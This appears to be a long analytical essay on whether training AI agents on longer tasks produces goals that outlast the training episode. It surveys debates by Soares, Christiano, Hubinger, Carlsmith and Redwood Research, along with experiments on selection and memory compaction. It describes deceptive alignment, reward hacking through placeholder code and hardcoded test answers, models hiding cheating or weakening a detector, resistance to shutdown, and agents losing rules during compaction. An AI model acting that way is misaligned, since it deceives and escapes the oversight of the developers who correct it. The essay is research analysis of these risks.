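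Shah's conclusion fits part of the checkout example well. A model trained on week-long episodes gets no reward for pursuing outcomes in the next decade, and a goal that ends with the week is enough for a perfect score. But a ten-year goal can also earn a perfect score, so his default depends on which of the two a model is more likely to learn. People who expect training to find goals that closely match the reward will agree with him, but those who expect goals to form without clear time limits, for reasons separate from the reward, may not.

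His argument is also weaker where the reward includes a forecast. A reviewer who judges a week of work by its likely effect over three years can favour longer-term goals even if training episodes get no longer.

Shah's prediction has mixed implications for whether short-sighted goals will become rarer. If any goal that ends with its episode counts as myopic, longer training could leave the share of myopic goals unchanged while making their horizons about 2,000 times longer, as when a model seeks a high score after a week instead of after five minutes. These goals would still fall far short of an ambition to control the future, but a week is long enough for a model to prepare a serious attack on a scoring system.

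### When a long run contains short episodes

Shah's estimate was informal, and a week of training could mean several things. OpenAI's statement that its internal model can work for hours, days or weeks is even less direct evidence about training, because it describes how long the model can run. A model trained on short attempts might run for much longer in use, particularly if the software around it saves its progress.

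Even a run that lasts 24 hours in training may be split into shorter episodes. Suppose developers divide the checkout run into four six-hour segments, score each separately and use each score to update only the actions taken in that segment. The patch earns 1 point in the first segment. The careful repair earns 0, 0, 0 and then 3. The agent chooses the repair in the first segment, but the 3 points come in the fourth, so that choice gets no credit and training favours the patch. If the grader also awards 2 points for good progress after six hours, training favours the careful repair, but still because of what the agent has achieved by hour six.

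A discount in the training algorithm can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions an hour and the algorithm multiplies reward by 0.999 for each action of delay. The careful repair's 3 points arrive 1,900 actions after the patch's 1 point, so they count for only about 0.45 points by comparison. The algorithm therefore reinforces the patch, even though the episode lasts all day. An algorithm with no discount and a single reward at the end avoids this problem because it gives every action the same credit, as Redwood Research's formula implied.

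Equal credit also has a problem, because thousands of actions share one score and most of them had little effect on it. Suppose the agent passes or fails at hour 24 and usually has about a 50% chance of passing, but one decision at hour 2 raises that chance to 60%. The developers would need about 200 attempts with the decision and 200 without it for the difference in pass rates to be twice its typical random error. If the decision raised the chance only to 51%, they would need about 20,000 of each.

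Making 40,000 attempts at a five-minute task takes about 139 days of agent time. For a 24-hour task, it takes 40,000 days, or almost 110 years. Developers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but they still have to pay for the computing. That cost gives them a strong reason to score progress along the way. Scoring only the work done so far shortens the effective episode, while scoring an estimate of how the whole job will turn out puts a forecast back into the reward.

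To work out what horizon a company's training rewards, we would need to know when each reward arrives, which earlier actions it affects and whether the algorithm discounts it. We can't infer any of these from the length of the longest run.

### Fitting a year into a training run

There is a simple limit on learning from real delays. If each update depends on the outcome of attempts made with the latest version of the model, the length of an episode determines how many updates can follow one another:

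| Episode length | Successive updates in a year |
|---|---|
| Five minutes | 105,120 |
| One day | 365 |
| One week | 52 |
| One month | 12 |
| One year | 1 |

These are upper limits, because they leave out the time that scoring and updates take. Running 10,000 copies for the same week gives a much better estimate of what worked that week, but the developers have to wait another week to find out how the improved model does.

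Developers can shorten the wait between updates by staggering the attempts. If a new batch of week-long episodes starts every day, results arrive every day, and developers can update the model 365 times a year instead of 52. But each result comes from a week-old version of the model, and it is less useful the more the model has changed since.

Longer attempts also take much more agent time. One week-long attempt takes as long as 2,016 five-minute attempts. Carlsmith observes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers may be able to provide a few examples of tasks that take many calendar months, but still find it infeasible to train on enough of them. This supports Shah's expectation that nobody will train in earnest on year-long attempts, at least where the year has to pass in the real world.

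A simulation can cover a long task in much less real time. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for 365 days, taking 20 actions a day at five real seconds each. It would take all 7,300 actions in a little over ten hours. Developers could run about 860 of these simulated years back to back in one calendar year. A price cut in the first simulated week could raise the agent's reward by bringing customers back eleven simulated months later, and training could then reinforce the price cut.

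Simulated time therefore weakens the argument from episode length, though less for some kinds of work than for others. Software tests and games can run quickly and still behave as they would in use. It is much harder to simulate how customers will respond to a new product over a year, or how a patient will respond to a new drug. An agent trained in a poor simulation may learn to exploit its mistakes, so its practice in long-term planning may not carry over to the real world.

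It is also unclear what horizon the agent would have outside the simulation. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which might consist of simulated steps, pieces of text or mouse clicks. If a simulated year takes ten hours of real time and 7,300 actions, a model trained to do well by the end of it might apply any of those three limits in a real shop. At 20 actions a day, 7,300 actions would also take a year. Training could respond only to what happened within the ten hours, so two of the three limits would give the agent a goal that extends far past its episode. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

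## Whether finishing long tasks requires lasting wants

If several goals earn the same score, the score can't explain why an agent would end up with the longest-term one. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) gives a different reason to expect goals to lengthen: an agent may be unable to finish long tasks unless it wants something. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who said language models had turned out to want very little and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. He called his post vague and its point almost tautological.

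### Steering back to a target

Soares's first premise is that long tasks in the real world are full of surprises that nobody can list in advance. In the earlier example, an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database, a job that would take a person 40 hours. The new database might reject every address that contains an accented letter, and later the old one might go offline for maintenance.

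His second premise is that an agent gets past obstacles only by finding a way around each one and then returning to the same target. An agent that switched to a new target whenever something went wrong would rarely finish. In an invented example with 20 obstacles, an agent that recovers from each one 90% of the time finishes the task only about 12% of the time. If it recovers 99% of the time, it finishes about 82% of the time.

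The third premise is Soares's definition of wanting. He says an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Under this definition, an AI that succeeds at long tasks while wanting nothing would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

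In an earlier comment that one of his defenders quoted, Soares argued that an agent couldn't make a complete plan at the start and then simply carry it out, because the plan would be far too big. With 20 surprises that could each turn out in three ways, it would need about 3.5 billion branches. Even a chess program can't give all its moves before the game begins. It is much more efficient to keep a reasoner running that deals with whatever happens.

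The first two premises have some experimental support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and tests agents on simple exercises designed to measure these traits. Scores on one adaptability exercise, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing faults in real software. The researchers call their results preliminary. Better models also tend to do better at almost everything, so the correlation would be high even if adaptability were only one sign of general ability.

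Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target an AI steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for. Humans evolved to want good meals and admiring friends, which once led to more descendants, but they later invented birth control. He expects an AI's wants to be a similar mix of things that accompanied success in training. An AI that has become very good at removing obstacles may then treat the people trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

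A later review of the post, apparently by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, connects this to commercial demand. According to the review, people worried about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve distant goals on their own, but investors want to change that because such a model can't found and run a company. If the investors succeed, that reason for relief will disappear. The review still recommends against including the post in a collection of the year's best, partly because the post left out several ways to avoid the problem. For instance, an AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh its wish to finish the job.

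Soares's definition also doesn't specify how long a want lasts or which obstacles it covers. He counts a chess program as slightly want-like because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. A commenter objected that the program does nothing if someone turns over the board. It overcomes only obstacles within the game, and nothing it does in one game is aimed at winning the next. The migration agent could likewise work around rejected addresses and maintenance all week, yet have no goals for the database once the last record is in place.

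### Thinking about the future and caring about it

A stronger claim, which would close that gap, grew out of a 2021 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), Hubinger defended systems that can reason about distant consequences while pursuing a myopic objective. Yudkowsky was sceptical. As the researcher John Wentworth summarised his position, a myopic solver can't solve a hard problem whose solution depends on what happens much later. A commenter, TekhneMakre, described the idea as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably produce chosen effects far in the future, something in the system must have reasoned about those effects.

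The argument so far concerns only how agents reason. In another discussion, TekhneMakre extended it to what they care about, claiming that the first 1,000 programs anyone found by searching for long-term thinking would also care about the long term, because nobody knows how to separate the two. This is the best-known wording of the claim, although people may associate it with Yudkowsky. TekhneMakre used a rock as an example. An agent that cares only about the next minute still has to think of the rock as a solid object, and solid objects last for years. Its picture of the world therefore extends well beyond the minute it cares about, and parts of its mind that plan over those longer periods might themselves start to steer events.

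But a myopic agent can know the rock will be there next year and not care. Hubinger likewise thought a myopic system would reason about distant consequences using the same deduction, prediction and search as any other system. Arguing from a mental model of Yudkowsky's views, dxu asked him whether a system that imitates a far-sighted planner well enough to be useful would also copy the planner's reasons to deceive. Hubinger agreed that it would, and said developers should therefore not imitate a planner that would deceive them. Yudkowsky responded to a related proposal, in which developers copy a trusted person and run the copy at enormous speed. He expected the copies to be imperfect, and lethal if they did vast amounts of work.

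TekhneMakre accepted that long-term thinking without long-term caring is possible, so the dispute is about how often training would produce it. The figure of 1,000 programs is a guess, since nobody has sampled such programs. Developers also start with a model that has learned from text to discuss pensions, climate and the next century, rather than picking at random from all programs that think ahead. The same model will then help with a soup recipe without any sign that the pensions still matter to it. This is evidence against the claim as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence about agents that have had heavy reinforcement learning on long jobs, because that training rewards steering events toward a result as well as knowledge.

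### Another prompt, another target

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, agreed with Soares that more powerful systems were more likely to want things in the behaviorist sense. But he thought Soares had overstated the link between such wants and long tasks.

Christiano's test for a system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X is to ask it about Y instead. If it does equally well, its skill lies in knowing which actions lead to which results, and the question supplied the target. For example, the migration agent might work around obstacles to move the records to the new database on Monday, then work around others to move them all back on Tuesday when given a new prompt.

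Christiano mainly objected that the argument shifts between two senses of "want". In the first sense, a system wants whatever its prompt names if it proposes good ways to get it and adapts when they fail. People can control this kind of want by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on a second kind, which people can't set or reliably test for, and which might lead an AI to undermine their safety measures. A system that finishes a long task has the first kind of want almost by definition, but Christiano considered it a sleight of hand to treat finishing the task as evidence of the second.

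One of Soares's defenders replied that critics had changed the question. Soares already believed that an AI could pursue X without wanting X, and the dispute was over whether it could pursue X without wanting anything. A person who describes how to destroy the world doesn't want to destroy it, but probably has other goals that answering serves. This fairly answers the charge that the agent has no goals at all, but it makes the argument less useful for predicting long-lasting goals, because "give a good answer" is a goal that ends with the answer.

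Christiano expected a system that earns high reward in many situations to want reward, something that reliably goes along with reward, or something that reward helps it get. He thought this tendency would grow with general competence and had little to do with the length of tasks. A system that wants reward itself resembles the on-episode reward seeker, so if Christiano is right, better training could produce more myopic goals. A system that wants something reward helps it get could have a very long-term goal, and earn reward now to serve that goal later.

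Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended Soares by narrowing the claim. He said that wanting was a matter of degree, and that language models already wanted things when developers gave them suitable prompts, training and software to run them in a loop. He wrote that an agent that wants whatever its prompt names would be "super safe" but would still want something. He thought people should argue separately about whether they could see and control what AIs want, once everyone had accepted that AIs want things. He and Soares agreed that people would be in fairly good shape if AI systems' reasoning stayed visible and honest as the systems reached and passed human level.

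Kokotajlo's version is easier to defend than Soares's original wording, but it drops most of what would make the argument alarming. The third premise then depends on whether people can still redirect agents as their tasks get longer. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason for optimism, which is that models trained to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also learned to follow instructions about programming and in other languages. The essay suggests that early AI systems competitive with humans might likewise keep following instructions when they have much more freedom to act than they had in training. But following an instruction in French is a much smaller step than following one that has become inconvenient during a week of unsupervised work.

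Some wants also end without anyone changing a prompt. Another commenter compared many human desires to an apple-pie business, which forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without aiming to survive. Someone replied that the owner's desire for money and status does last. Similarly, an agent's wish to finish the migration could disappear on Friday while a wish for high scores remained.

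### Six months of work, one hour at a time

In another case from the discussion, nobody gives the agent a long-term target. Suppose developers want an AI to work towards a six-month objective. They let it act for an hour at a time, and a person rates each hour's actions by how useful they look for that objective. If the project runs for 26 weeks of 40 hours, the person gives 1,040 ratings.

The commenter who proposed this thought an AI trained this way would be far more likely to want a good rating for the current hour, or something close to that, than to want the six-month outcome. The project would still move towards its long-term goal because the person keeps judging the work against it. Carlsmith makes the same point with a single adviser in his billion-dollar example. The commenter thought many corporations also achieve long-term aims without the parts that do the work wanting them.

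This arrangement can still handle the surprises Soares describes. When the database goes offline in week nine, the person and the AI can both take that into account in the next hour. But the person now does some of the steering that Soares had in mind, and has to do it well. They would give a high rating to a shortcut that looks sensible in week three, even if it ruins the project in week 20.

Whether companies would choose hourly review depends on how much they would lose by it. The commenter thought it unclear whether an AI that aims only at good ratings would do much worse over the long run, and noted that training on long-run results is expensive even when "long" means two hours. Current practice falls between hourly review and full autonomy, since OpenAI's researchers often had to step in and help direct longer tasks.

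### The debate and the agents of 2026

When Soares wrote, language models could not manage large engineering projects. Agents have since completed the Bun port, and OpenAI's internal model for long runs is more persistent than its predecessors. Persistence has grown along with success on long tasks, as Soares predicted.

Christiano expected much the same. In 2023 he said that AI systems were already getting better at longer tasks and that this ought to count as evidence. He also complained that Soares's side had not named a task that would require wants. Success at longer tasks therefore doesn't show which view is right, and neither does an agent's ability to work around a blocked connection or a failing test.

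Soares and Christiano could each claim the Bun agents as an example. Claude wrote empty placeholders to get the code to compile, which Soares could see as the stubborn pursuit of a target that wasn't quite the intended one. Christiano could point out that the target came from the instruction and that a new rule fixed the problem. Models that write expected test answers into their code also fit both Soares's idea of a tangle of correlates and Christiano's idea of a desire for reward.

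One participant gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that beat a randomly chosen bookstore novel at least half the time, and an 85% chance, if so, that models "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. These imply about a 60% chance of both. But the participants never agreed on how to measure whether a model was tool-like. Another critic called that question nearly the whole disagreement, and the forecaster suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate it. A novel is also a poor test of Soares's argument, since a novelist meets few unforeseen obstacles. Christiano pointed out that a writer can handle foreshadowing by first deciding what will happen and then planting the hints.

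A different objection from 2023 is now weaker. One commenter argued that the agency in language-model agents came from software that people had designed and understood, so there was little reason to expect hidden goals behind it. The commenter warned that this argument would fail if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since trained a model specifically for long-running tasks. People can no longer assume that the model's persistence comes from the surrounding software, though this doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own.

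Better tests would compare models of equal general ability, some of which are much better than others at long tasks. If Soares is right, the models that are better at long tasks should steer more stubbornly toward their targets, whereas Christiano's view implies little difference. Researchers could also reverse an agent's instructions halfway through a long run, as in the earlier test, to find out whose target it is pursuing. Or they could give it a new job the next day, with an easy opportunity to advance the previous day's job, and see whether it takes that opportunity.

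Soares's argument supports a fairly limited conclusion about the third premise. An agent that finishes a 40-hour database migration without help has kept working toward some target despite many obstacles, and demand for longer unaided work will favour agents that can do this for longer. The target could be the company's, the grader's or one of the agent's own. The agent can finish the migration without caring what happens to the database afterwards.

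## How a goal could reach past the training episode

Training on week-long episodes doesn't reward a model for caring about next year. Researchers have proposed several ways such a goal could still arise, and Carlsmith sorts them by what training contributes. A model may acquire a lasting goal for other reasons, and training may fail to remove it. Or training may extend the goal's time horizon, because a model that cares about the future has a reason to behave well while developers are grading it.

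### Goals without an end date

One proposal is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". Carlsmith argues that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain time takes extra work, and that developers may not know how to do it.

When several goals earn the same reward, simplicity could affect which one a model learns. Evan Hubinger gives an analogy from image recognition in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. If developers train a network to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then swap the colours, the network sorts the recoloured shapes by colour. Sorting by shape would have worked just as well in training. Researchers call a built-in tendency like this an inductive bias.

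It is unclear how strongly a bias towards simple solutions would favour goals without limits. Picking out one minute of the day takes about 10.5 bits of information, which is very little for a model with billions of parameters. Hubinger also stresses that nobody understands these biases well. He cites experiments in which researchers gave copies of the language model BERT the same further training. The resulting models sometimes handled new material alike and sometimes quite differently, so training may not always produce the simplest solution.

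A goal can also be short without containing a time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to, so nothing that happens after the episode matters to it.

Even so, a lasting goal might form later, if a model tries to make sense of its own motives. Training might first produce a mix of habits and impulses involving gold coins. On reflection, the model might decide that it really wants as many coins as possible, forever. Some people have arrived at very long-term aims in a similar way, through moral philosophy. Carlsmith doubts that these people are a good guide to AI, because many people do difficult intellectual work without ever reflecting like this, and those who do reflect often choose short-term goals.

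### Imitating people who plan ahead

Language models first learn to predict text, and people with long-term plans wrote much of that text. A model asked how a famous founder would run a company can reproduce the founder's thinking, including plans for the next ten years. If the model is actually running a company, those plans could have real effects, and the model might keep pursuing them after the work that developers reward has ended.

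However, a model can think about the future without valuing it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that has to look several moves ahead to predict a good chess move, but may care only about predicting accurately. The founder's plans may also disappear as soon as the prompt sets a different task.

Imitation also makes a real long-term goal hard to detect. *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models* proposes checking whether a model steers its text towards later outcomes, but participants in the discussion disagreed about what would count as evidence. One pointed out that a prompt describing an inoffensive assistant would make any model steer away from offensive content, whether or not it was short-sighted. Only steering without such a prompt would begin to suggest a longer-term goal.

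### Selection across episodes

Selection between whole agents, as in the earlier StarCraft example, can favour behaviour whose benefits come in later episodes. Some training methods include this selection as an outer loop that compares several models and copies the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether such a loop would make short-sighted learners act for future benefit.

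One test, which resembles the earlier game of taking and giving, is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The agent cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

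An agent that defects always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero, so the basic algorithm counted only the current round. Agents trained this way almost always defected, as the experimenters intended.

The experimenters then added population-based training, in which several agents learned side by side and copies of the top 20% replaced the bottom 20% at regular intervals. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the cooperator ranks higher, even though it could gain half a point in any single round by defecting.

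Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. The first was that an outer loop can reward results over a longer period. When they used one that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. The second was the correlation described earlier, between cooperating now and having cooperated in the last round, which can mislead Q-learning even without an outer loop. They reported that the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five Q-learning runs.

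A forecasting test gave similar results. Learners had to predict two numbers. The best prediction for each was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners with an outer loop often accepted a larger error in the current round to get the easier target.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number, which set their probability of defecting. An agent that simple can't represent the future, let alone care about it. So the experiment is good evidence that selection can produce behaviour that helps in later rounds, but it provides little evidence about whether selection produces long-term goals.

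Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which each recommendation changed readers' interests and their likelihood of coming back. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak model might pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

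As a remedy, the experimenters moved agents between separate copies of the environment, so that a different agent benefited from each act of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this usually reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every round. The remedy didn't work well in the news service.

AI companies run a looser outer loop when they test finished models and decide which to release. They compare far fewer models than population-based training does, so the selection may be weak. But Redwood Research argues that repeatedly rejecting models that visibly misbehave favours more patient kinds of misalignment. One example is an "influence seeker", a model that wants to be in use for its own sake and will give up reward now to stay in use. Redwood Research expects its goal to reach about as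 far as the next round of selection or the end of its deployment, which is past the training episode but well short of decades.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* later applied the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. The results are harder to interpret, since a language model has read a lot about the game and may cooperate because people recommend it. One researcher has suggested running such tests in an invented language, so that the model can't rely on familiar text.

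*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models on tasks in which they act, receive feedback and act again. When the reward depended on the final outcome, the models behaved most like a full planner. When the reward covered one step at a time, they behaved most like a rule that values information only for the next step. The closest match changed at a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.7. How far ahead the models planned therefore depended on the reward, as sceptics of longer goals would expect. But planning is easier to observe than goals, and the comparison doesn't show what goals the models would have once the rewards ended.

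### Behaving well now for the sake of later

Training plays a more active part in Hubinger's argument, which starts with a model whose goal is slightly wrong. In a game where a coin always lies at the right-hand edge of the screen, a model can do well by wanting to go right instead of wanting the coin. Developers can move the coin and train the model on its mistakes, but each correction improves its score by less than the last. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. Eventually, its knowledge may match what the developers reward more closely than its goal does. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang.

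Training could make the model want whatever it understands the developers to want, but Hubinger thinks this is hard to get exactly right. A duckling treats the first thing it sees as its mother, a simple rule that usually works but fails if people raise the duckling. A model could similarly learn to do what one person says, or what a certain computer records, instead of what the developers want, and training would have to correct each error separately.

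Training could instead keep the wrong goal but make it long-term. A model that wants to keep going right for years, and understands that developers will change that goal if it doesn't collect the coin, has a reason to collect the coin now. Hubinger compares such a model to Blaise Pascal following the Bible to avoid hell, without caring about the Bible. The long-term goal raises the model's reward because it corrects all the model's mistakes at once. *Distillation of "How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?"* adds that training has a longer path to genuine alignment, because genuine alignment requires a very specific goal.

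Carlsmith's main objection is that training changes a model in small steps, each of which must raise reward. Suppose an agent cares about fast web pages, but its developers reward sales, and training has 30 days left. The agent loses one unit of speed each day it does what the developers want. If its goal survives training, it can gain five units a day afterward.

The agent has a reason to play along only if its horizon is longer than 36 days, because it needs six days after training to recover the 30 units it gave up. Between one day and 36, a longer horizon changes neither the agent's behaviour nor its reward, so small updates have nothing to reinforce.

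Carlsmith compares changing a model's goals through training to changing a person's brain. He doubts that a tiny change could make a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family care above all about the distant future. But he doesn't rule the mechanism out, since people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve through small improvements. Part of a model might also, by chance, start trying to do well in training because of a weak long-term drive, one among many drives. Training could then gradually strengthen that part.

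The argument needs several other conditions to hold. Wheaton lists four in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, including goals about the outside world and goals that extend across episodes. Redwood Research adds that the thought "I'm only doing this for my long-term goal" may never change what a model does in training. If so, the model might lose that thought through disuse and simply come to value good performance.

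### Whose reward counts

A model that cares about reward might care only about its own reward on the current episode, or about the reward of every copy that shares its parameters. A 2026 essay on reward seekers argues that this depends largely on what the model regards as itself.

Text on the internet usually treats an AI model as a single individual with a name, and some developers train a model to have a stable character. If that character training comes before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that comes to value reward may count every copy as itself. As weak evidence, the essay cites an experiment in which researchers asked a model built to cheat for reward to write a prompt for a cheating detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though nobody would use the detector on that episode. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern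 about a conversation ending, which suggests it partly identifies with that conversation.

When episodes affect one another, training penalises a model for caring about reward outside its own episode. Suppose a model cheats on a task and can then earn a separate point for confessing honestly. Confessing would let developers close a loophole worth half a point in each of 100 later episodes. An on-episode reward seeker confesses to get the point. A model that cares about every copy's reward hides the cheating, because closing the loophole would lose later copies 50 points in total. It misses the point for confessing, so the training update works against its concern for other copies. Copies that work on a shared program can face a similar choice if each earns reward only for its own part, because helping another copy takes time from that part.

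The penalty might narrow the model's concern to its own episode. That could be a small change, since the model would still want reward and only whose reward it cares about would differ. A model that cares about every copy's reward, but only for today, would also have no reason to resist a change that takes effect tomorrow.

Alternatively, the model might keep its wider concern and hide it until training ends. Its close attention to how developers grade it would help, and models that hide their concern may pass inspection more often. But hiding it requires discipline, because the model often has chances to help other copies. A paperclip maximiser has less trouble holding back, because it knows it can do little to advance its goal during training.

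For models deployed in the near future, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance of on-episode reward seekers, 20% of beyond-episode reward seekers that don't protect their goal, and 25% of ones that do. Part of its case for the on-episode kind is that these models will probably be bad at protecting their goals and that some training episodes will probably interact. Most episodes now seem to run in isolation, so a goal that reaches past the episode might survive training even if the model does nothing to hide it.

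These percentages are subjective estimates that assume the model is a reward seeker. If the chance of that were 30%, for example, the two beyond-episode kinds would have a combined probability of 13.5%. Hubinger thought models probably wouldn't care literally about the reward signal, because it is complicated to pick out in their surroundings.

### What longer tasks change

Longer tasks don't have to mean longer training episodes. *MONA* (2025), for example, describes a way to train an agent on a long task one step at a time, using an overseer's approval in place of later rewards. Where episodes do get longer, the effect differs from one mechanism to another:

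| Mechanism | Effect of longer tasks |
|---|---|
| Goals have no end date by default | Slightly stronger |
| The model imitates far-sighted people | Unclear |
| Selection favours models that do well across episodes | Mostly weaker |
| A far-sighted model behaves better in training | Stronger, unless training takes proportionally longer |
| A reward seeker cares about every copy's reward | Depends on how developers reward shared work |

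A goal with no end date is simpler than one with an end date, and longer episodes barely change the difference. Specifying one minute in a month takes about 15 bits, only five more than specifying one minute in a day. The product of the work probably matters more. A model can do well in a chat by caring about the qualities of its reply, but an agent that moves a company's records leaves behind a database that people will use for years. If the agent comes to care about the database, nothing in that goal limits it to the episode. This effect comes from working on things that last rather than from the length of the episode, so a ten-minute repair to the same database could have a similar effect.

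A model assigned to run a company for a year is more likely to imitate a far-sighted founder than a model assigned to fix a bug. But heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks may make the model imitate people less. Without evidence on which effect is stronger, we have no clear reason to expect imitation to give models longer-term goals as tasks get longer.

Long episodes should weaken selection by an outer loop, because they leave time for fewer rounds. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds. Starting every attempt in a fresh copy of the environment also leaves little to select for, since nothing an agent does can help it in the next attempt. Selection could be stronger if agents return to the same project many times during training. Some researchers now deliberately train language models across episodes, as in *Scaling In-Context Online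 Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026). By Carlsmith's definition, if reward in later episodes can reinforce actions in earlier ones, those episodes are all part of one longer episode, and a goal that covers them doesn't reach past the longer episode.

Longer tasks give the most support to Hubinger's mechanism. In the web-page example, playing along benefits the agent when its horizon is more than 1.2 times the remaining training time. An agent with a one-day horizon would play along only during about the last 20 hours, while one with a one-week horizon would do so for about the last six days. If week-long tasks produce week-long goals, small increases in the horizon could start to affect reward much earlier in training. However, the agent would have to know roughly when training ends, and if training also takes seven times as long, six days is about the same share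 of it as 20 hours was before.

How far a reward seeker's goal reaches depends a lot on how developers divide long projects. If many copies share a project and each receives its own reward, training has more opportunities to penalise concern for the others. If all copies receive one reward for the finished project, helping one another is the best way to earn it. The whole project then counts as one episode, and even an on-episode reward seeker has a goal that extends to its end. Redwood Research thinks the risk from such a model depends heavily on how long it believes its episode is, and a model might regard its whole deployment as one episode.

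## Goals carried in persistent memory

An agent can pursue a goal across sessions even if training never rewarded it for caring about the future. It can write the goal to persistent memory, where a later session can read it and continue the work.

### How an agent remembers

A language model works from its parameters and its context, which is the text it is currently processing. The context has a maximum size, and each session starts with a new one. To remember anything else, an agent needs software that stores text and later puts it back into the context.

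The simplest form of persistent memory is a file of notes. The agent uses a tool to add to the file, and the software loads the file at the start of every session. When the file gets too long to load, the software searches it and retrieves only the passages that look relevant. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes how an early system, MemGPT, let agents decide what to keep in context and what to move to outside storage.

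Long runs also depend on summaries. When the context is nearly full, the software has the model summarise its work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can happen many times in a run, and the model writes each later summary from the one before.

Several copies of a model can also share a memory store, so one copy's notes become part of another's context. None of these methods changes the model's parameters. Further training after release would change them, and deleting a file would not undo its effects.

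### Six months of one-hour sessions

Suppose a company wants to move its online shop to a new payment system by 30 June. From January, it runs an agent for one hour every weekday, or about 130 sessions. As in the earlier six-month project, a reviewer scores each hour's work, but here the work includes a note for the next session. The agent is an on-episode reward seeker.

On Monday the agent opens a file that lists the aim, the deadline, the completed work and the next step, which is to test refunds. It tests some refunds and records which ones failed, because that earns a good score. Tuesday's session has no information about Monday's except the file, and it starts on the failed refunds, also to earn a good score. In March the payment company changes its software, and that day's session rewrites the plan. By the end of June the shop has its new system, although no session had a goal that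 extended beyond its own hour.

The aim is in the notes rather than the model. If someone edits the file so that the aim is to close the shop, the next session starts closing it, with the same model. If the company switches to another developer's model and keeps the file, the move to the new payment system continues. The aim still belongs to the company in the sense that matters most for control, because the company set it and can withdraw it. Deleting the file in April would end the project, and none of the sessions would have a reason to object.

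That would change if the model added an aim of its own to memory during a session, such as keeping the project going after June. In later sessions, the model might then follow an aim that no person had chosen and that it didn't start with.

The model also affects what goes into the notes and how later sessions respond to them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated these effects by varying which model wrote a summary and which acted on it. The agents had to follow company rules, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs, whichever model was acting. When DeepSeek's or Anthropic's model wrote it, they broke them in 33% to 93%. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summary and 53% with DeepSeek's. The acting model mattered too, since DeepSeek's summaries led to far more violations by DeepSeek's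 own model than by Claude. Much of GLM-5.1's good record came from writing better summaries, so it shouldn't be credited with a firmer commitment to the rules.

### Keeping the task and losing its limits

Memory could preserve an assignment, as it did for the payment system. The assignment could also drift as the agent rewrites its summaries, or a pattern could spread because the copies that record it influence later copies.

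Experiments on compaction have found that agents tend to keep the task and lose the limits on it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. The agents could recover the goal and their progress from their files, but the rules existed only in the context.

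The same thing happens in ordinary use. Salle and colleagues took 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

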